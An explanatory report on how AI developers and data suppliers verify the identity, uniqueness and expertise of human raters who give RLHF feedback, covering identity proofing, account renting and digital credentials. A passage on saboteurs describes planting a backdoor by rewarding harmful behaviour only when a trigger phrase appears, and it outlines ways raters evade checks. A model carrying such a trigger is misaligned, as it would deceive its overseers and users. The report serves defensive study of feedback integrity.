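# Verifying the identity and expertise of people who give feedback to AI systems

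## How human feedback reaches a model and what has to be verified about the people who give it

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude pay large numbers of people to judge what the models write. These raters compare answers, correct them, write better ones and point out faults, and the companies use the results to train and check their models. Most raters work remotely for an outside firm and never meet anyone from the company whose model they work on. Verifying raters means confirming that they are who they say they are, that they know what they claim to know, and that they do the work themselves.

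Human judgments enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as one of three methods that developers apply once a model has learned to predict text. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, which suits mathematics and code. Developers use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, chiefly style and preferences that people find hard to put into words.

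### From one judgment to a trained model

A rater's task can be short. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used internal documents and the account of a person who works with the material to describe one OpenAI project. The rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads a prompt from a real ChatGPT user, without seeing the username. The rater then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several ChatGPT answers. The instructions call for answers in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

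When a rater compares two answers, A and B, many interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers often reduce a preference for A to a record that A won and B lost. This record, called a preference label, is a relative judgment, so both answers may be wrong and A only less wrong than B.

The developer then uses many thousands of such labels to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

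P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater will prefer A. Equal scores give 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the labels that raters gave more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. The push on the score difference is also about 2.7 times as strong for B. An unexpected label therefore moves the reward model more than an expected one, whether it comes from a specialist who noticed an error or from somebody clicking at random. The formula has no term for who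 the rater was, so all raters' labels count the same unless the developer weights or filters them beforehand.

In the last step, the model under training writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. No human looks at most of these answers, so a label on one pair can affect replies to prompts that the rater never saw. Some developers leave out the reward model and train directly on the labeled pairs, but their models depend no less on the labels.

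In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe feedback collection as a function of the example, random noise, and a human whose desires fit some consistent set of rewards. They add that this picture is wrong in several respects. It is still useful because it describes a single well-meaning judge who sometimes makes mistakes, and so leaves out judges who lack the necessary knowledge, hold several accounts or want the model to fail.

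### Specialists, suppliers and contractors

As well as preference labels, developers buy rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what makes an answer ideal. *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* follows a worker called Katya, who joined a project where hundreds of people were writing prompts, then an ideal answer to each, then a rubric for that answer. A Chinese account of the same project, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains that a computer can test whether code runs, but there is no equivalent test for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics. An error in a rubric affects every answer that the developer grades against it, whereas a wrong label affects only one comparison.

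Other raters do safety testing. They try to draw harmful answers out of a model so that the developer can correct them, and they need a good deal of freedom to do it. Casper and colleagues point out that Anthropic's early raters could hold open-ended conversations with the model on any subject, and that the same freedom would let a hostile rater plant harmful examples. Some raters review the work of other raters. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained a document for contractors who check other contractors' work, including for signs that an AI model did it. A dishonest or incompetent reviewer does more harm than a dishonest rater because the reviewer also decides whose labels are kept.

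Developers usually find these people through a supplier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that recruit credentialed professionals for companies such as OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, according to 凤凰网, and Cox found that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Managers spoke only of "the client", and Katya never learned whose model she was training.

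Lambert writes that a developer buying feedback data first agrees on long instructions with the supplier. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract worth about half a million dollars. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because their quality is poor. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The supplier has most of the contact with raters, and the developer mostly sees their labels, so a developer that wants to know who its raters are has to rely on the supplier's checks or infer something from the data.

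The people who give feedback are also becoming harder to check, less because of fraud than because the work left to them is harder. Lambert, in a book last revised in November 2026, reports that AI-generated text has largely replaced human writing in instruction tuning. Academic studies find that AI-generated preference labels perform comparably to human ones, but the leading developers still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. In Lambert's view, humans remain essential at the edge of what models can do and for establishing correct answers. If that is right, the judgments still bought from people are mostly the hard ones, and a buyer who needs an outside specialist can seldom tell a good answer from a plausible one.

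### Four claims about a rater

A supplier that describes a rater as verified may be claiming any of four things: that the account belongs to the real person named on it, that this person has no other account, that they have the stated expertise, or that they do the work themselves. These claims are easy to confuse because all four are true of an honest rater.

An account can have one competent, hard-working user and still be registered to a person who doesn't exist. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reported that criminals sell complete synthetic identities for as little as $200, and that these can pass the "know your customer" checks that banks run on new clients. If a capable specialist worked under such an identity, the labels would be good, and a supplier that checked only the labels would not detect the false identity.

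A translator might register twice, once under her maiden name and once under her married name. Both names are hers, she knows both languages well, and she does every task. But a project that wants two independent opinions on a translation may get hers twice.

People can be unqualified for a feedback task even when no one has lied about their expertise. Carla McCanna, who had a master's degree in journalism, told Nieman Lab that a recruiter for Outlier approached her about a role as a "writing expert". She had no experience of data work, but the title matched her training. A graduate hired on those terms and then moved to questions about tax law would be unqualified, even though she would be a real person with a single account who did all her own work.

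One contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work, and admitted using AI for "a little boost". Identity and credential checks can miss this, since someone with a valid passport and a relevant doctorate can still use AI. They can also miss account renting, in which the qualified person passes the identity check and somebody else logs in afterwards.

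*How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) reports that Nigerian raters worked for Outlier for months while using a VPN, which made their internet connections appear to come from another country. After TikTok videos spread the method, Outlier demanded government identity documents and froze thousands of accounts, including those of long-standing raters. By Ukoh's account, the Nigerian raters were real people who did the tasks but gave a false location. Checking their identity documents could not establish whether their labels were any worse as a result.

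Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A passport scan doesn't show whether a rater knows chemistry, and a rater who passes a chemistry exam may still let someone else use the account next week. Names and degrees change slowly, so a supplier can reasonably check them when a rater signs up. But a check at sign-up is almost no help in establishing whether the account holder does the work, because that can change from one task to the next.

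### Bad raters and their motives

Careless raters want to be paid for less effort. Casper and colleagues observe that paying by the task encourages this. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist who did annotation work for the supplier Invisible Technologies and was paid more the more tasks she finished. Some careless raters give the same answer every time. Others guess, which is harder to detect, according to *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024).

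A worker's high approval rating is weak protection against careless feedback. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, bought labels on Amazon's Mechanical Turk from workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. In the first two batches, of 1,000 posts each, agreement between workers was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected 0.80. Manual inspection showed that several prolific workers had labelled posts without reading them. According to the study, bad workers keep their high ratings because many customers fear retaliation on review sites and so hesitate to reject bad work.

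Raters who overstate their qualifications want access to better-paid projects. They can be hard to spot because they may be conscientious, reading everything and giving reasons for their ratings. But they have trouble with answers that sound right and are wrong. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, despite having unlimited time. Those people had not overstated their qualifications, and someone without legal training has little chance of doing better on a legal brief.

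In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. A rater who does this by running many accounts usually wants more pay. The attack adds bad labels and also harms careful workers. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes an attacker who submits the same random answers from several accounts, which leaves careful independent workers in the minority, and they lose the task. Collusion between several real people has much the same effect, except that they share the proceeds.

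Saboteurs want the model to get worse. One contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and wondered how much difference it made when hundreds of others were rating too. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that doubt some support. If 90% of careful raters prefer A to B, the fitted difference in scores is about 2.2. If people who guess replace a fifth of those raters, A's share falls to 82% and the difference to 1.5. If people who always choose the worse answer replace the same fifth, A's share falls to 72% and the difference to 0.9. The reward model still scores A higher, but by a much smaller margin.

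That reassurance depends on honest raters judging the same kind of prompt. Casper and colleagues describe a saboteur who rewards harmful behaviour only when a particular phrase appears, so the model behaves normally the rest of the time. They wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how feasible this was with preference labels, though a similar attack on instruction tuning had needed very few examples.

A supplier cannot tell a rater's motive from a label. Cox's contractor sometimes guessed and sometimes sabotaged, and a random click looks the same whether the rater is bored or hostile. Motive matters more for choosing defences, because a careless rater will seldom go to much trouble to get past a check, while a determined saboteur may do excellent work for weeks.

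### What a label is for

A developer can judge whether a rater is qualified only after deciding what the rating is supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, supplying evidence, or exercising authority.

In the extension model, raters answer as the designers would if they had the time, for example on whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Raters therefore need to predict what the designers want, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. OpenAI took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants' labels matched their own, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off.

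On the evidence model, designers treat the label as a reason to believe something they did not already know. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. Expertise has its ordinary meaning here, and excluding people who lack it is justified. Labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether offensive words quoted from a popular song are acceptable. For that, the developer needs either a representative group or people who know the community well, and a doctorate is irrelevant. The false locations in the Outlier case therefore matter for some questions and not others. A rater in Lagos whose account is registered in Texas can check an algebra proof as well as someone in Texas can, but supplies misleading evidence when asked, as a Texan, whether a phrase is offensive.

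The authority model is the least familiar. Coyne argues that on some disputed questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, developers should seek binding input from the public. The raters then resemble a small legislature. Their labels count because they are a random and representative group, so they need no special knowledge. Since a rater with a second account would get a second vote, the central check is that each rater is a real person with only one account. An entrance exam would be harmful because it would make the group less representative.

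Developers have seldom been this explicit. In its 2022 instructions, OpenAI asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard, and Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters so often disagree. If so, a supplier that removes people for disagreeing will sometimes remove people who read the instructions differently. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and selected them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. They did not filter raters by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor.

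Coyne recommends splitting the work by the kind of question and recruiting, instructing and checking raters separately for each kind. This would cost more than using a single pool. It would also require suppliers to record what each rater is qualified to judge, which customers cannot tell from the single "verified" mark used now.

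## Confirming who is behind an account

Suppliers usually start with identity proofing, which means establishing that an account belongs to a particular real person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation of the trade in rater accounts, describes how this works at Outlier, a platform of the data company Scale AI. To get an account approved as "ready to task", an applicant enters a name, address and phone number, confirms the phone through a link, uploads an identity document, gives tax details and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. Software does most of the checking because the companies want to add people quickly.

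*Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-63-4, 2025) is one standard for judging a process that confirms identity. NIST, the US standards agency, writes it mainly for federal bodies and the identity services they use. It divides the work into three steps. In resolution, the service collects enough information to single out one person among its users. In validation, it confirms that the documents are genuine and the details on them are true. In verification, it confirms that the applicant is the person the documents belong to.

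### The document, the records and the face

NIST grades evidence by how carefully the issuer checked the person and how hard the evidence is to copy. A phone or bank account can count as "fair" and a driving licence as "strong". A passport with a chip can count as "superior" because the issuer has signed its data cryptographically and a computer can check the signature. A photograph of a licence provides less evidence, so software looks for signs of tampering, compares the machine-readable strip with the printed text, and tries to confirm that the camera is pointing at a physical document rather than an edited picture. Under NIST's rules, the software may accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones.

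Those limits are loose. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them use forged documents. Software that only just met both limits would accept 5 forgeries and reject the other 45, along with 95 genuine documents, so about two thirds of the people it rejected would be honest. NIST recommends offering rejected applicants a trained human reviewer.

Even a perfect forgery contains details that can be looked up, so the service has to compare the applicant's name, government number and other core details with an authoritative source, such as the department that issued the licence, or with a regulated database that draws on such sources. It must also check that the applicant isn't dead. These checks are an important defence against synthetic identities like those that Fadilpašić found on sale. They are weaker against a fraudster who has opened a credit card in the invented name, since a commercial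 database may then hold a credit file for a person who doesn't exist. NIST's examples of authoritative sources are all American. A supplier that recruits in Kenya, Romania and the Philippines needs an equivalent in each country, and where it has none, it is relying mostly on how the document looks.

Software checks that the document belongs to the applicant by comparing its portrait with a new image of the applicant's face. NIST allows at most one wrong match in 10,000 comparisons between different people, and at most one wrong rejection in 100 comparisons of the same person. No demographic group may have an error rate more than 25% higher than the overall rate. NIST doesn't accept quizzes about an applicant's personal history as a substitute.

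Each of these checks can catch fraud that the others miss. A forged licence with the applicant's own photograph on it will match the applicant's face, so only the document and record checks can catch it. Comparing faces is the only way to catch someone using a stolen licence, because the document and the records are in order.

### Liveness checks

A face match proves little if the applicant can hold a printed photograph up to the camera. A liveness check tests whether the face belongs to a live person in front of the camera, either by analysing the image or by asking the applicant to move. NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts succeed in testing. At a 7% success rate per try, an impostor would have about a 52% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent tries, so a service also has to limit retries and watch for bursts of attempts.

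In an injection attack, an impostor inserts forged images or video, often made with generative AI, between the camera and the comparison software. NIST considers every kind of remote proofing vulnerable in some way, including live video calls with a trained agent. A liveness check makes the attack harder because the forged video has to pass it too, but NIST concedes that this can't stop every case. It therefore requires services to check for signs that the images did not come from a real camera and for traces of manipulation. Agents on live calls must also make unpredictable requests.

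The 7% limit applies only to tests in which somebody presents a photograph, mask or screen to the camera. A product that meets it may still do badly against generated video that bypasses the camera. NIST sets no maximum for such injected video, but it requires services to test their software against available forgeries, record how many the software misses, and give the results to clients who ask. A feedback supplier that buys identity checks should ask for these results periodically, because a miss rate from tests on last year's forgeries is probably too low for current ones. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, had already urged standards bodies to reconsider how much confidence a selfie check deserves when nothing else supports it.

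### Phone, payment, device and location

Services supplement document and face checks with cheaper ones. An applicant who returns a six-digit code within ten minutes shows that they control the phone that received it. Reporting the exact amount of a tiny deposit shows that they control the bank account it was sent to. A tax number links payments to a name in official records, although NIST doesn't accept knowledge of a US Social Security number as evidence of identity.

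Recent changes can also point to fraud. NIST recommends checking whether a phone number has just moved to a new device, how long an email account has existed, whether the mailing address is a rented box, and whether many applications are arriving in a short time. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so services must give people who fail a check a way to contest the result.

Location matters a great deal to feedback suppliers because pay depends on it. AlgorithmWatch found that companies such as Outlier pay the customary rate in each country, so the same work earns far more on an account from a rich country. Documents and address records show where someone is registered, and a network connection suggests where their device is, but people can disguise the connection, as the Nigerian raters in Ukoh's report did.

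### What the assurance levels establish

NIST combines these checks into three identity assurance levels. Each also covers the threats of the level below.

| Level | Evidence and setting | Threats that NIST designed it to limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One acceptable document or account; remote or in person; face matching optional | Automated mass sign-ups, synthetic identities, misuse of leaked personal data |
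| 2 | One superior item, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair; remote or in person | Targeted attacks, basic forgeries, stolen documents, simple tricks on applicants |
| 3 | The same evidence as level 2, with a trained agent on site or at a controlled kiosk; the service keeps a biometric sample | Advanced forgeries and deception, and applicants who later deny having enrolled |

A supplier that never meets its raters can't verify them above level 2. Even at level 2, the service checking identities may have mailed a code to a confirmed address instead of comparing faces, and a relative could intercept the letter. NIST requires these services to record which method they used for each person, so a developer can ask its supplier how many raters were verified each way.

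Level 3 would be impractical for hundreds of thousands of casual raters in many countries. It would be reasonable to require it for a few dozen specialists who work on dangerous material, or for reviewers who decide whose labels to keep.

### One person with several accounts

The cheapest way to find duplicate accounts is to search for registrations that share a passport number, tax number, phone number or bank account. Matching passport numbers misses a person with two nationalities who registers once with each passport. Services can also compare device fingerprints, which are profiles of a device's hardware and software, but two accounts on the same laptop may belong to one person or to a couple who share it.

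A face search can find people such as the translator with accounts under two surnames. The software compares each new face with every face on file, so wrong matches become more likely as the pool grows. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). An error rate of one wrong match in 10,000 comparisons is tolerable when a service compares one applicant with one document. In a search through 900,000 faces, the same rate would produce about 90 wrong matches for every applicant.

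NIST therefore separately requires that no more than one in 1,000 searches wrongly identify somebody. In a pool of 900,000, that means roughly one wrong match in 900 million comparisons. A service can get closer to that figure by making the software stricter, but it will then miss more real duplicates. Even within this limit, if the supplier ran one search for each of its 900,000 raters, it would wrongly flag up to 900 people. NIST forbids services to turn anyone away on a search result alone. A human has to check the match first, because the two faces may belong to twins.

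None of these checks detects an operator who controls forty accounts, each in the name of a different real person, because every document, face and tax number is different. Only shared devices, connections or payments, or similarities in the answers, might reveal the operator.

### Proving uniqueness without a name

Searching for duplicates this way also means storing documents and face data, which thieves may steal. Adler and colleagues, including lead authors from OpenAI and Microsoft, propose an alternative called a personhood credential, which would let people prove to an online service that they are real without revealing who they are.

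An issuer, such as a government office, first confirms that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. This step has an offline part, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document, because an AI system cannot convincingly pass as a human offline. The person then keeps the credential on a phone or other device. When the person joins a service, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

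The device also gives the service a pseudonym that works only there. The device can compute this pseudonym from a secret inside the credential and the name of the service. The same person then always has the same pseudonym on Outlier, so Outlier can refuse a second account or recognise someone it has banned. Another platform receives a different pseudonym and cannot connect the two. Adler and colleagues require this to hold even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

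Adler and colleagues point to British Columbia's Person Credential as a similar existing scheme. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such credentials, uses the same arrangement of user, issuer and service, and describes a system that uses iris patterns to establish that each user is unique. Adler and colleagues stress that biometrics are optional, since a state could, for example, give one credential to each holder of a tax number.

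For raters, the idea fits best with Coyne's authority model, which requires one account per person but no names. In ordinary paid work, the supplier needs a name for tax and payment, which removes much of the privacy benefit. The separation between services could also be a drawback if a developer bought labels from two suppliers, because one person could rate for both and neither the suppliers nor the developer could tell from the credentials.

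Adler and colleagues want several organizations to issue credentials, so that no single body controls access to the internet. But each issuer can guarantee only that it has given a person one credential, so someone eligible with three issuers might open three accounts on a platform that accepts them all. The rightful holder of a credential can also open an account and let someone else do the rating, regardless of the issuer.

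### The market in verified accounts

NIST lists seven threats to identity proofing, from automated sign-ups to forged video, but account renting is not one of them. Renting begins only after a real person has honestly passed every check, and work on the account may then continue for months.

Two AlgorithmWatch reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, investigated the trade by posing as participants. They followed a Facebook advertisement to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, where one of them used the name "Bartolome" and a Spanish phone number. A man calling himself Felix, who had a Kenyan number, wanted a Spanish resident's details so that he could open an Outlier account to use or possibly sell. He started the registration while disguising his location, and Outlier sent a text message to Bartolome's phone. When Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document, the reporters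 broke off contact. Felix had told them he obtained ten such accounts a day.

"Bartolome" also tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan offered one for $70 that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid, and he demanded another $30. They paid that too, and he demanded $50 more. They then gave up and never received the account.

In a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account owner who offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. A man in India offered to sell Tudor an Indian account for $25, a price that reflects the low pay there. Six people in Kenya also replied. One, Victor, offered to do maths, chemistry and biology, and said the Canadian owner of another account gave him 50%. Jonathan, who said he was a mathematician, sent images of an Italian account he had worked on. Mugo said he managed a team of workers but had no accounts left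 for them, because Outlier had blocked all 40 and he could not work out why.

The investigation leaves little doubt that people openly advertise and seek such arrangements, but it is weaker evidence that the accounts work as their sellers claim. The reporters stopped before Outlier had checked a document or a face, they never logged in to a rented account, and the one seller they paid cheated them. Victor and Jonathan had an obvious reason to exaggerate their experience. Mugo's story is perhaps the most believable, since he gained nothing by telling a possible partner that he kept getting caught. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

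Other investigations suggest that the trade is large. Briefly's *AI training is booming* summarises a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake AI training accounts. Facebook removed about 40 of the groups for breaking its rules. The Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* identified a similar trade in driver accounts for delivery and taxi apps, across 80 groups with more than 800,000 members in total. Most of these apps require a valid licence and a background check, and Uber and DoorDash forbid drivers to share accounts (Fortune, 2025). Membership figures don't show how many accounts were traded, but identity documents and a ban on sharing have evidently not stopped the trade.

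AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly, but said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work. It also said that it uses several layers of safeguards, including "real-time behavioral signals", and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them when necessary. A rented account has already passed identity verification, so only the other safeguards can detect that someone else is using it.

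A rented account can do more harm than a false location alone, because any degree or exam result on it belongs to the owner and is no evidence of what the person doing the work knows.

### Paid accomplices in remote hiring

The best-documented examples of people passing identity checks for someone else come from remote hiring, and none of the cases below involves a feedback pipeline. They are useful because the employers relied on many of the same checks. The FBI's alert *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026) concerns thousands of workers whom the North Korean state directs to take jobs at western companies. The FBI estimates that the state receives 85–90% of the revenue.

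These workers increasingly pay Americans, often people with money troubles, to stand in for them. The helpers appear on camera, attend interviews, verify false identities, and give fingerprints or take urine tests. Some keep an employer's laptop running at home while the North Korean controls it from abroad. A paid helper can pass a liveness check because a real person is in front of the camera. According to the FBI, some North Koreans then hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job for a fraction of the salary.

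False documents have also got past checks. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress investigated three employees of an Australian healthcare company. Two had suspiciously similar passports, and the bills they had submitted as proof of address contained odd wording. Each passport might have passed on its own, which is a reason to compare applicants' documents with one another.

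A simple question sometimes tests a person's identity better than a document does. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a man who claimed to live in Florida when he applied for a job at Nisos, a company that tracks this kind of fraud. The interviewers asked how he had been affected by a hurricane they had made up, and he reported minor rain and wind.

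Huntress says that such workers often do the job they were hired for. If any became raters, their labels might be good, and the greater danger might be to confidential prompts and unreleased models. The FBI says the workers almost always take data, since most have to record their screens for their superiors.

The FBI tells employers that no single sign reliably identifies these workers. It recommends "identity in depth", which means combining access controls with many weak signals and continuing to verify identity for as long as the person works there. To see why combining signals helps, suppose that 1% of accounts are rented, and that a warning sign appears on 60% of rented accounts and 10% of honest ones. An account with that sign has only about a 6% chance of being rented. If it has three independent signs of the same strength, the chance rises to about 69%.

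The three signs may not be independent. An honest rater who flies home to visit family may log in from a new country, on a borrowed laptop and at strange hours, all because of the trip. Even if the signs were independent, almost a third of the accounts with all three would be honest. The FBI warns of an unusually high risk of false positives that could harm legitimate workers, and says that lists of suspicious names are unreliable and can hurt victims of identity theft. It advises careful calibration and substantive review of cases.

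### Checking again while the work goes on

The most direct response to account renting is to repeat the face check at unpredictable moments. If a supplier checks a random 5% of sessions, a rater who works sixty sessions in three months has about a 95% chance of being checked at least once. Someone who rents the account and can get the owner in front of a camera for four out of five checks still has about a 45% chance of failing at least one over those sixty sessions. Renting becomes less attractive because the owner has to stay available and will presumably want a larger share of the earnings. But repeated checks won't catch family members who share an account in the same room, because the owner is there to pass them.

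Honest raters would also fail occasionally. In this example, each would face three checks on average in three months. At NIST's limit of one wrong rejection in 100, about 3% would fail at least one check, or 300 people in a pool of 10,000. The supplier should therefore review a failure before anyone loses an account. It can also get more from the same number of checks by concentrating them on sensitive projects and on people who review others' work.

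Many suppliers also monitor the work itself. Katya, the worker in 凤凰网's account, had to accept a background check and install monitoring software before starting at Mercor. At Outlier, up to 19 trackers follow workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to complaints that the privacy group noyb filed in four European countries on 27 October 2026. Bot Mutiny adds that DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be used to replay a whole work session as video. The complaints also describe demands for identity documents and face video as invasive and repeated without explanation.

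Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) noted in early November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing. NIST counts keystroke patterns and mouse movements as biometrics when a service uses them to recognise people, and requires explicit, informed consent for biometrics in identity proofing. It is harder to say whether consent means much when people lose the job if they refuse.

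This kind of monitoring also has a technical weakness as a defence against account renting. Software trained on a rater's typing can detect when somebody else takes over the keyboard. But if the renter has done all the work since the first day, the software has been trained on the renter's typing and will detect nothing unusual. To avoid this, a supplier would have to record a sample of typing during the identity check, while the owner is on camera, and compare later typing with it.

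## Checking credentials, interviews and entrance exams

A supplier that has confirmed who a rater is still doesn't know whether that person understands tax law or chemistry. It can ask for a credential, which is a statement by a university, regulator or other third party that the person has a qualification. It can also test the person directly. Projects that need specialists often do both.

### Claimed, shown and confirmed qualifications

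The weakest evidence is the applicant's own word. In The Tynan Files, a newsletter, a journalist describes applying to Outlier for work that paid slightly better than fast food. Outlier wanted a bachelor's degree in a writing-related field from a "Top 50 University" or, preferably, a master's from a top 100 one. Applicants had to send a CV, a cover letter, their LinkedIn details and their grade average, agree to a background check and a short video interview, and then pass an exam. Everything on a CV or a LinkedIn page comes from the applicant, so only the background check, the interview and the exam could give Outlier independent evidence, and only if it carried them out.

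A photograph of a diploma or licence is somewhat better evidence. Forging one takes some effort, though usually less than forging a passport, because most diplomas have no chip or machine-readable strip. A reviewer in Manila is also unlikely to know what a degree certificate from Bologna looked like in 1998. Comparing diplomas with each other, as with passports, may reveal forgeries made from the same template, but a single careful forgery will probably pass.

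Confirmation from the issuer is much stronger evidence than a diploma because the applicant doesn't control the answer. A university's records office, or a service acting for it, can confirm that a person took a particular degree, normally with that person's consent. Many medical and legal regulators publish registers that anyone can search. The register of Britain's General Medical Council, for instance, shows whether a doctor currently has a licence to practise and whether they are on the specialist register. A diploma can't show whether a doctor is still licensed, because doctors who are struck off keep their diplomas.

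A match in a register shows only that a licensed doctor of that name exists. Someone who shares the name, or has signed up under it, can copy the doctor's registration number from the same public page. So the supplier has to confirm that the person whose identity it checked is the doctor in the register, for example by comparing dates of birth or by sending a code to an address that the regulator or the doctor's hospital has on file. Honest applicants will sometimes fail the comparison, such as a translator whose degree is in her maiden name.

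Confirming a credential with its issuer can also be slow or difficult. Some universities have closed, some countries have no searchable register, and a records office may take days to reply. A supplier that has to provide 200 lawyers within a few days will be tempted to accept a photograph of a credential without checking it with the issuer.

### How a digitally signed credential works

Confirmation would be faster if applicants could carry it with them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, has a format for this called a verifiable credential. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, set out the standard, and Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0*, explain it with the example of a graduate called Pat. If Pat applied to become a rater, the process would go like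 this:

1. Example University, the issuer, creates a small file stating that Pat is one of its alumni. The file also names the university and gives the date from which the statement is valid.
2. The university signs the file with a private key that only it has. If anyone later changes a single letter, the signature no longer matches.
3. Pat, the holder, keeps the signed file in a digital wallet, for example on a phone.
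4. When a supplier asks for proof, Pat's wallet puts the credential into a "presentation", which Pat can sign with a separate key. The presentation can name the supplier it is meant for, which makes it harder for someone who intercepts it to use it elsewhere.
5. The supplier, acting as verifier, uses the university's public key to check the signature. It also checks the file's structure, its dates and whether the university has revoked it.

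The supplier never has to contact the university about Pat, and a forger who can edit a picture of a diploma can't produce the university's signature.

Revocation matters more for licences than for degrees, because a regulator can suspend a doctor's licence while her degree remains valid. The W3C's method uses a status list, a string of ones and zeros in which each credential has its own position. The supplier downloads the whole list and looks up one position, so the issuer can't tell whose credential the supplier is checking. Sporny and colleagues advise issuers against keeping a separate list for each credential, because every download would then reveal which one the supplier was checking. A doctor might well not want her regulator to know that she rates chatbot answers. The supplier also needs to recheck the list from time to time, because a licence can become invalid after sign-up.

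Selective disclosure lets Pat prove a chemistry degree without revealing a date of birth or grades. In one version, the university computes a digest of each statement in the credential, a fixed-length code that changes if the statement changes, and signs the set of digests. Pat then reveals only the statements that the supplier needs. The supplier recomputes their digests and confirms that they are among those the university signed.

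Credentials can mislead if the issuer divides the information carelessly. Sporny and colleagues give the example of someone who is a staff member in a computing department and a postgraduate student in economics. If the university certifies the two roles and the two departments as four separate facts, that person can present "Staff Member" and "Department of Economics" together. A supplier recruiting economists would then wrongly accept them as a member of the economics staff, even though each certified fact is true.

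### What a valid signature leaves open

Verifying a credential establishes that a particular issuer made the claims in it and hasn't withdrawn them. It does not establish that the claims are true, as Sporny and colleagues state. The W3C standard allows anyone to be an issuer, including a private individual, so a diploma mill could issue worthless degrees with valid signatures. The standard leaves the supplier to decide which institutions to trust for which qualifications.

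The person presenting a credential may also not be the person it describes. A parent can hold a child's credential, for example. An issuer can even leave out the graduate's identifier, which makes the degree a bearer credential that anyone who has it can use, like a concert ticket. This is good for privacy but makes the credential nearly useless for hiring raters. The data model has no mechanism for checking that a presenter is entitled to use a credential, so implementers have to add one, usually by binding the credential to a key that only the graduate controls and asking the presenter to prove they control it.

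Even this proves only that somebody has Pat's key. Pat could present the credential honestly at sign-up and then rent out the account. Sporny and colleagues also warn that attackers could combine AI systems with credentials to pose as humans, so the "holder" who replies to the supplier's request may not be a person.

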